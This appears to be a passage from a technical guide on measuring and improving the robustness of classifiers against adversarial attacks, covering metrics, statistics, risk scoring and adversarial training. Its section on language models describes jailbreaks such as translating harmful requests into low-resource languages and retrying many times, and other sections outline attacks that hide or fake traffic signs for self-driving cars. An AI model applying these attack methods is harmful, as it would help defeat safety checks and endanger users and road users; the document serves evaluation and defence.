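robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n

attack success rate = (number of successful attacks) / (number of attacks counted)

An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so any image the classifier gets wrong without an attack lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

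Suppose the screening team tests 1,000 prohibited images. The classifier blocks 900 of them unaltered and 600 after the attack, so its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy 60%. The attack success rate depends on what the team counts:

| Successes | Out of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 images that the classifier first blocked and now allows | the 900 it first blocked | 33% |
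| The same 300 images | all 1,000 | 30% |
| All 400 images that it allows after the attack | all 1,000 | 40% |

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that many papers require the classifier to get the original input right, while others accept any change of label. Under the looser rule, an attack would count as successful even if it made a service block a prohibited picture it had previously missed.

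The 33% figure describes the attack best, because the other 100 images needed no attack. But this measure can also make a poor classifier look good. A second classifier that blocks 700 images unaltered and 560 after the attack has a success rate of only 140/700, or 20%, yet it lets through 40 more of the attacked images. Publishing clean accuracy alongside the success rate prevents this confusion, because readers can then calculate robust accuracy, which with this denominator equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

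### Why an attack gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change to an image, but no attack tries them all. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. Finding one that fools the classifier proves that the photograph is not robust, but an attack that finds none may have missed a change that works. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the images tested.

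A few hundred or thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random testing is unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no change within a certified radius of an image can alter its label. If attacks and ordinary errors account for 400 of the 1,000 images, and proofs cover 420 others, true robust accuracy lies between 42% and 60%. The remaining 180 images are undecided, so a stronger attack can lower the 60% and a better proof can raise the 42%.

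This one-sidedness can save computing time. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built three sets of attacks, using from 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the model per image. If a new defence looks weaker under the 4,000-pass set than the existing defence does under the 12,000-pass set, more passes can only make it look worse, so a team can reject it after a third of the passes. This comparison assumes that the 12,000-pass set was strong enough against the existing defence, whose figure is also an upper bound.

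### Drawing and reading a security evaluation curve

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed measuring at the design stage how far performance degrades under simulated attacks. A security evaluation curve shows this, provided the team keeps the test images and the attacker's knowledge fixed as it raises the budget. Two invented classifiers might give these points:

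| Budget (brightness levels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 84% | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Classifier B | 89% | 82% | 73% | 55% | 22% |

A is more accurate on unaltered images, but B overtakes it between 2 and 4 levels and leads by 24 points at 8 levels, the budget in the team's threat model. If all 100 daily adversarial uploads were of this kind, B would stop 24 more of them. But if the figures in the first column held for ordinary uploads, B would also make about 60,000 more mistakes a day. Choosing between them requires judging how much harm each kind of mistake does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

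The accuracy curves of real defences cross as well. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the usual reference point, one defence had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another 58.9%. The second defence did better at larger budgets, and it scored slightly higher, 60.4 to 59.5, on a measure based on the area under the whole curve. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

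The horizontal axis can also show the attacker's effort. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compared 15 attacks and 16 defences, plotted accuracy against both the budget and the number of iterations or queries. For a service that allows 50 uploads per account per day, the second plot shows how many accounts an attacker would need.

### The iCub experiment

An experiment on the iCub, a humanoid research robot, shows how much a test at a single budget can miss. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) attacked the robot's system for recognising objects that a person has shown it and named. A ready-made deep network turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, called deep features, and a simpler classifier uses these to choose among 28 objects, such as particular cups and detergent bottles.

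The researchers compared three versions of the simpler classifier: one with straight boundaries between classes, one with curved boundaries, and one with curved boundaries and a rejection rule. In both curved versions, the score for each object falls as the features move away from that object's training examples. The rule rejects a picture as adversarial when no object scores above zero, and the robot can then ask a person for help.

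As the L2 budget grew, the accuracy of the two ordinary classifiers fell at a similar rate. With the rejection rule, accuracy rose at first, because rejecting an altered picture counted as a correct response, and then declined more slowly than the others in most tests. Melis and colleagues suggest that slight changes moved pictures into sparsely populated regions of the feature space, where the rule rejected them. Larger changes moved them into regions full of training examples of the wrong object. The classifier could no longer distinguish an altered detergent bottle from a cup, although it still looked like detergent to a person.

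Melis and colleagues described the rule as a strong improvement in most cases. Biggio and Roli, who had worked on the experiment, later made the narrower claim that the rule was effective only against small perturbations and caused some extra errors on unaltered pictures. A test at one small perturbation budget would have shown only the benefit. A stricter threshold improved security but rejected more unaltered pictures.

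The researchers traced the weakness to the deep network beneath the classifier. They altered pictures by an L2 distance of 10, either randomly or adversarially, and measured how far the deep features moved. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average and adversarial changes by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. Adjusting the classifier can't fix this instability.

### The smallest change and the most confident error

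The attack on the iCub searched for the most confident error possible within a set limit on how much the image could change. This shows how serious a mistake can become at that limit, whereas finding the smallest change that causes a mistake shows how close the image is to being misclassified.

Suppose the screening service sends images to a moderator whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips might leave a prohibited image rated "allowed" with 51% confidence, so the moderator would see it. An attack that uses the full perturbation budget might raise the confidence to 99%, and the service would publish the image without review. Robust accuracy counts both cases equally as errors.

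Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness that correspond to these searches. One is the highest loss an attacker can cause within ε, averaged over all inputs. The other is the average or median size of the smallest successful perturbation. The average perturbation size can mislead. It is 8 levels if every image needs a change of 8, and also if half the images need 1 and half need 15, but in the second case an attacker with a budget of 4 can fool the classifier on half of them.

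This is part of Biggio and Roli's case against minimal perturbations, which they say give assurance only against an average level of change. Their objection applies more to averaging the distances than to searching for the smallest ones. Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance found for each image and plot the share of images whose distance exceeds each ε, so one run gives the whole curve. The curve doesn't measure confidence, so a service with a moderator needs both kinds of test.

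### Sampling error

If 600 of 1,000 attacked images keep their correct label, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, but another 1,000 images would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n images is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000) = 0.60 ± 0.03

The result is 60%, give or take 3 points. With 100 images the margin would be almost 10 points, and the team would need about 9,200 images to reduce it to 1 point.

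Comparing two classifiers on the same images can reveal smaller differences. Suppose a second classifier gets 630 right, a 3-point lead. If the two were tested on separate sets of images, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But if both saw the same 1,000 images, the team can ignore the images on which they agree. If 70 images fool only the first classifier and 40 fool only the second, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the lead is probably real. The team should therefore save the result for every image as well as the total.

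The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were chosen for the test. If a better attack would have fooled the classifier on another 100 images, the true figure is 50%, well outside the interval. Running the weak attack on 100,000 images would give a very narrow interval around the wrong figure. The interval also assumes that the test images resemble those the service will receive.

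### Damage that an average hides

The same 60% can conceal very different results for different kinds of content:

| Content | Images tested | Still blocked after the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Violence | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Weapon sales | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Forged documents | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Someone selling forged documents faces a classifier that is 10% robust. Small groups also have large sampling errors. For 5 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to tell whether next month's version is slightly better. The direction of an error can matter as much as its frequency. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

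An average over one kind of perturbation is also a poor guide to performance under another. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, the defence that ranked first of 20 under L∞ had a robust accuracy of 66.5% when every pixel value could change by up to 8 levels. Its accuracy was 9.1% under L1, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes and so lets an attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. The limit was 12, enough to switch 12 of an image's 3,072 values from fully off to fully on. Training against several distances at once did not remove the problem, since one defence trained against L1, L2 and L∞ ranked third under L1 but 15th under L∞.

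An attacker can choose whichever method works on a particular picture, so the team should report robust accuracy for each method, such as faint noise or cropping, and for all of them combined, as AutoAttack does.

### Scoring attacks on language models

With an image classifier, the tester knows the correct label and can check whether the attack made the prediction wrong. With a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the resulting text is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that this makes attacks on language models harder to define, limit and score. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people who aren't experts struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. There is also no natural perturbation budget, or limit on how much the attacker may change the input. An altered photograph of a cat must still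 show a cat, but a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so attackers may write anything.

A defence must also leave the model useful, since a model that refused every request would be perfectly safe but useless. No single test set measures usefulness. Companies often update their models without notice, so a repeated test may involve a different system. Rando and colleagues argued in part that strong attacks are hard to find automatically. This has become easier as AI agents have begun to invent attacks, but the scoring problem remains.

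Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what a model must never produce, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is their reply to the objection that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Some prompt injections are easier to score. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent the email the attacker wanted.

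An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small language models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 (2.7%) when another language model scored whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the tested models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

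An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, the chance of success within 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues also sent one model each request 100 times without any attack. The judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of requests that eventually succeed against the number of attempts, much like a security evaluation curve.

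In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. Comparing one attack's success on a single attempt with another's best of many attempts fails the first condition, however large the sample. It is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

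The second condition is difficult to meet when a language model acts as the judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. These were hard cases because the selection left out obvious refusals, so judges probably do better on ordinary answers. But attack success rates are calculated from flagged answers. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

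The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. In a calibration set where half the answers are harmful, its precision is 90%. In a test of 1,000 answers of which 50 are harmful, it flags 45 harmful and 95 harmless ones, so its precision is 32%. Multiplying the 14% flagged in the test by the calibration set's 90% precision gives 12.6%, although the true rate is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against assuming that precision carries over from calibration to test.

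If the judge's two error rates carry over instead, the team can recover the true figure:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with the attack, the model under test and the subject of the request. A tester who wants a trustworthy figure therefore needs people to label a fresh sample of answers, both flagged and unflagged, for each attack and model.

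## Measuring the harm to the whole system and its users

A wrong prediction causes harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. When the image-screening service labels a prohibited picture "allowed", a moderator may remove it after the first complaint, or nobody may ever open it. In a robust accuracy figure, that picture counts the same as one that a million people see. Researchers have studied the difference between error and harm most closely in self-driving cars, where it is easy to check whether the car stops at a stop sign.

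### From a misread stop sign to a junction

Driving software combines information from several camera frames before it acts. A detector looks for objects in each frame, and a tracker links the detections over time. The tracker usually accepts an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. A planner then decides how the car should respond to the tracked objects, and a controller carries out the plan by braking or steering. To make the car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is too close to stop in time.

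Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often published attacks make a self-driving car fail to stop at a stop sign. They printed signs carrying three attacks, filmed them from the road from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often four detectors missed them in each of nine distance bands. They then put these miss rates into a simulated car with a complete tracker, planner and controller. The average miss rate for the five pairings of attack and detector ranged from 5% to 71%. The car made ten runs per pairing at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. In every setting where it handled an unaltered sign correctly, it also stopped for the altered one.

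The 71% figure overstates that attack's effect, because the detector also missed an unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. The miss rate for an unaltered sign would be 66% if averaged the same way.

Where the detector misses the sign matters more than its average miss rate. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker kept it. Suppose a tracker drops an object after six consecutive misses, a setting that Wang and colleagues also tried. If misses were independent, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row would be 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. Real misses probably cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, but the attack must still succeed almost continuously over a short stretch of road.

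The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. They focused on the distances that matter for braking and used each sign size as often as a camera on a moving car would record it. The share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one attack at 35 mph, it rose from none of ten runs to all ten, while the detector's average miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%. The original attacks had failed partly because their designers ignored the tracker and the brakes.

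Even the original attacks did harm under other conditions. With gentler braking, one of them made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. This is probably because a car that brakes gently must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and the attack works better. An earlier attack, in which a patterned T-shirt hides a pedestrian from the car, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average. A finding of no harm therefore applies only to the car, speed and scene tested.

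### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) moved from simulation to commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built the attacks on public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three runs each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. The other two hid the stop sign from one car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detection models.

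Part of the explanation is that many cars store a sign once they have detected it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as though the sign were there. Hiding a sign from such a car means hiding it for the whole approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each period with independent probability x. Then:

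chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and m = 5, the chances are 3% and 97%, although testing the detector alone would give 50% for both attacks.

Storage can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car model did not store signs and still resisted all six attacks. The low test speed also gave the cars more time to detect each sign. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit in their rooftop car park, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph they would take less than 4 seconds. If a car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with x = 90% would hide the sign on about a tenth of passes at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for ordinary traffic.

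Tests with fake signs have produced much higher figures, as the formula predicts. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove cars of two commercial brands past images designed to register as traffic signs. With ten passes per scenario, the cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. This test measured only the display. In a separate simulation, a fake stop sign made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, which earlier attacks never did. The new image fooled the detector from as far as 30 metres, about twice the range of one earlier attack, leaving more time to affect the car's behaviour.

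### Choosing what to count as harm

System tests need control conditions as much as detector tests do. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test a stop-sign attack disguised as a red camellia on pedestrians' T-shirts. A single pedestrian made the driving model report more stop signs but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two pedestrians who walked in step with the car, each wearing half the pattern, stopped it in 5 of 10. However, an ordinary picture of the flower stopped it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the attack would lead by two or more stops about one time in three by chance if the adversarial changes had no effect. The evidence that movement mattered is stronger, because the same pair never stopped the car when they stood still.

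A loose definition of success can produce a high attack success rate even when the attack does no harm. *Off the Rails* (2026) reported a 100% attack success rate for a patch of random texture on one driving planner, although the patch did not change the collision rate. The paper treats the figure as spurious, and the random patch was useful because it exposed the problem.

Combining different harms into one score can also hide the differences between them. *AD²* (2026) uses a common driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops for good halfway and hurts nobody. Counting only crashes would lose information too. When *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an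 attack on data that cars share with each other, braking came late in 4 of 10 cases, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

The screening team faces the same choice of measures. It could record how many people saw each missed picture, how long the picture stayed up and what it showed, and separately count the legitimate pictures that were blocked.

### Risk assessment from assets to ranking

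Testing a whole system is expensive, so a team has to decide which attacks to study first. Risk assessment ranks them by combining the likelihood of each attack with the harm it would do. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, adapted a NIST scheme for company networks to machine learning. They argued that libraries of test attacks can't measure risk alone, because they ignore where a model runs and what access an attacker would have. For the screening service, an assessment might go as follows:

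1. List the assets: the training images, their labels, the model file, the upload channel and the moderators' decisions that feed later training.
2. List the attackers and their access. An uploader can submit pictures and see the resulting label, while an employee who labels images can change the training data.
3. Match attacks to that access. The uploader can attempt evasion or extraction, but can't run a gradient attack directly on the secret model.
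4. Estimate the likelihood, which depends on how often people try each attack and how often it works.
5. Estimate the impact on viewers, on people shown in the pictures, on uploaders and on the company.
6. Rank the attacks, choose countermeasures and repeat the assessment after each change.

To compare attacks, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts to judge pairs of attributes, such as whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain similar data or to tamper with a sensor. They then used a standard method to convert the answers into weights. Extraction through queries ranked among the most severe attacks, along with attacks that need only a model's final decisions or similar public data. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. A service that learns from its users' uploads may give attackers that ability, so its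 team shouldn't copy the ranking unchanged.

The 2021 framework also represents chains of attacks as a graph. For example, breaking into a computer that stores training data may let an attacker poison the model, which then makes wrong decisions elsewhere. Scoring the break-in and the poisoning separately would miss this connection.

### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automated most of this process. Shabtai had also worked on the 2021 framework. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and a language model rewords the questions to suit the system. Answers about access and possible harm become numbers from 0 to 1. FRAME then scores each attack in four steps:

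- **Feasibility.** It multiplies the answers for every condition that the attack requires, so one impossible condition makes the product zero. It then takes a logarithm and rescales the results across all the attacks from 0 to 1.
- **Success rate.** It looks up success rates in a collection of published experiments, giving more weight to systems that resemble the owner's.
- **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combines them as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
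- **Risk.** It multiplies the likelihood by an impact score and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

Suppose a digital attack on the screening service has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.75, giving a likelihood of 0.6. A physical version, in which the attacker photographs an altered print, has a likelihood of 0.2. Their combined likelihood is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and with an impact of 0.5 the risk score is 3.4. Feasibility is rescaled relative to the other attacks on the list, so 0.68 is not the probability of an attack. The paper describes impact as rising with the number and severity of the harms, but in its printed formula impact falls as they increase. Anyone reimplementing FRAME should follow the description.

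The published success rates are a weak point because, for hiding signs from the four commercial cars, the papers' average was almost eight times the rate measured in the road test. A language model compiled the collection, and its extraction errors add to the uncertainty. A manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware classifier and a model that scores product reviews. The people who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the five risks FRAME ranked highest. Three specialists then discussed the results and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They had already seen its output, which may have influenced them, and nobody compared the scores with later attacks. The specialists also recommended asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring might reveal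 one that needs many.

FRAME can also rescore a system after its owner adds a defence. For the review-scoring model, the top evasion attack's score fell from 5.984 to 1.795 when retraining on adversarial examples cut the assumed success rate to 30%. But the original score already included a success rate, and FRAME multiplied that score by the new rate instead of replacing the old one. If the attack had originally succeeded 60% of the time, replacing the rate would have halved the score to 2.992, still above the 2.849 for the next risk, an attack that slows the system down.

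### The expected loss of the screening service

An estimate in money lets the team compare a defence with its cost:

expected daily loss = attempts per day × chance of success × average loss per success

Suppose 90 of the 100 daily attacks succeed and each success costs $20 on average, including pictures that nobody opens. The expected loss is $1,800 a day. If a defence cuts the successes to 40, the loss falls to $800 and the defence saves $1,000 a day before its own costs. The result changes in proportion to the number of attempts, which the team may know only roughly:

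| Attempts per day | Loss without the defence | Loss with the defence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $360 | $160 | $200 |
| 100 | $1,800 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 500 | $9,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |

If the defence costs $600 a day, including the cost of false alarms, it pays for itself only above 60 attempts a day. The team therefore needs only enough evidence to decide whether the attack rate is above or below 60, not an exact figure.

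Attackers may also respond to the defence. If everyone whose picture is blocked tries once more, and each retry has the same, independent chance of success, 64 of the 100 pictures get through the defended service and 99 get through the undefended one. The saving drops from $1,000 to $700.

An average loss can hide rare disasters. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $10 and the other costs $10,010, the average is $20. At 90 successful attacks a day, a $10,010 loss would happen about every 11 days. The company's loss can also be much smaller than the harm to the people who see a picture or appear in it, so a team that counts only the company's losses will underestimate the impact.

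### What incident records show about likelihood

Public records are a poor source for the attack rate because they count reports, not attempts. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. These incidents include accidents as well as attacks, and the two are hard to separate because contributors often leave optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, blank.

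*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and overrepresent those involving large companies in English-speaking countries. A small screening service might have no entries because nobody attacked it, nobody noticed the attacks, or no newspaper reported them. Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate without the number of systems and how long they had been in use.

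*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE, draws on both real cases and demonstrations by security testers. That makes it useful for choosing attacks to simulate, but the number of entries doesn't measure how often criminals use those attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis of ATLAS data covering 500 attacks and another, which also used the AI Incident Database, covering 89 real-world scenarios.

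Surveys can uncover incidents that never made the news. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents. But people can report only the attacks they noticed, and the finding predates the widespread use of AI agents. A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), found that all six types of attack it studied were relevant in practice. A team can use this evidence about feasibility in its threat model, but it doesn't show how often the attacks happen.

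The service's own uploads are better evidence. If moderators inspect a random 10,000 of the day's million pictures, they should find one of the 100 adversarial examples on average, but they have a 37% chance of finding none. If they find none, the 95% upper limit would still be about 300 attacks a day, with an undefended loss of $5,400. A larger sample would narrow the range, provided the moderators can recognise adversarial pictures.

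### False precision

A score such as 5.984 is calculated from questionnaire answers and experiments with other systems. One objection is that these inputs are guesses, and managers will trust the resulting number too much, especially when it is given to three decimal places.

Shapira and colleagues present the scores as a way to set priorities, which requires only that their order be roughly right. The owners of the review-scoring system agreed with the ranking because manipulated reviews would damage the platform's credibility, whereas users or administrators would soon notice a slowdown. Bitton and colleagues partly guarded against careless guesses by asking experts to revise answers that contradicted each other and then measuring agreement between the experts, which was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement shows that the weights don't depend on one person's opinion, although eight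 experts can share the same mistake.

Changing the inputs is an easy way to test how precise a ranking is. If the success rate behind a purely digital attack's score were 80% instead of 70%, the score would rise by 14%. For the review-scoring model, a change of that size could reorder the third, fourth and fifth risks, which score 2.849, 2.737 and 2.682, but it could not move any of them above the two evasion attacks, which score 5.984 and 5.593. The owners can reasonably deal with evasion first, but should treat the other three as tied until they have better evidence.

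## Hardening the model

After measuring the damage, a team can try to make its classifier more accurate under attack. Adversarial training changes the model's parameters, randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, and input purification cleans the image before the model classifies it. Only smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but it also takes the most compute to run.

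### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training searches for parameters that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for parameters that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues write this as one search inside another:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(x + δ, y; w) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the result. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

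1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, choose a random starting point within the budget and run several steps of PGD against the current model.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Move the parameters a little against their slopes, then repeat with the next batch.

The program makes new adversarial examples for every batch because each update changes which perturbations work. Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the ordinary parameter gradient at the exact worst-case image also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since PGD finds only an approximate worst case and most networks have kinks where the slope jumps. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

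The three-feature classifier from the simulated attack had the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.12 could lower the score of the image (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) from 0.4 to −0.02. If this kind of training removes the two smaller weights and leaves 2x₁ − 0.5, the image scores only 0.3, but the attacker can lower that by at most 2ε = 0.24, to 0.06, so the classifier still blocks it. However, the classifier now ignores x₂ and x₃, which may be the only clues to some other prohibited image.

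Training can also fail outright. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes returned the same label for every input, although they learned well from unaltered images. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained against a one-step attack instead of PGD learned to handle only the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

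### From 2017 to the current records

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 (8 brightness levels). It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. It scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, so testing with only that attack would have overstated its robustness by about 10 points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network kept 89.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, a much larger change but on a much easier task.

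Later researchers encountered robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical case in which accuracy on attacked test images jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data, then fell as training continued. A team can limit the harm by saving the model regularly and keeping the version that performs best on attacked images that are not in the final test.

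More training data also helps, even if the extra images are synthetic. Researchers now generate millions of them with diffusion models, networks that learn to turn noise into pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compiles results in which one network design had a robust accuracy of 63.35% with 1 million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million, although the second network also trained for longer.

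Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024, so no result from 2025 or 2026 had displaced these records:

| Test set | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
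| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard is not a complete record, and very large networks trained on images from across the web have gone higher on ImageNet.

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method applied to networks that others had already hardened. Small variations around the average value of a network's internal feature carry little information about the label, but an attacker can still exploit them. MeanSparse replaces any value close to the average with the average itself. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under L∞ attacks from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

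Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients, because flattening small variations also sets their slope to zero. They therefore tested a smaller network with Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and the method still raised its accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that tries not to change the flattened features, which reduced the method's gain on the smaller network from 2.33 points to 2.00. The gain is probably real, but these tests did not use the record-holding network, so 73.71% seems the safer figure for CIFAR-10. RobustBench invites adaptive tests of its entries for the same reason.

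In work published in 2026, Huang and colleagues improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy without setting a new record. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those that a diffusion model computes from the original. Trained with 50 million synthetic images, their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 72.03% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 95.13%, which is 1.5 points above the record holder's. On ImageNet at 4/255, their best robust accuracy was 56.42%.

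### The cost in compute and clean accuracy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that training against a 10-step attack multiplies the computation needed for each update by nine. Their network that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and training it took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Once trained, the hardened network needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

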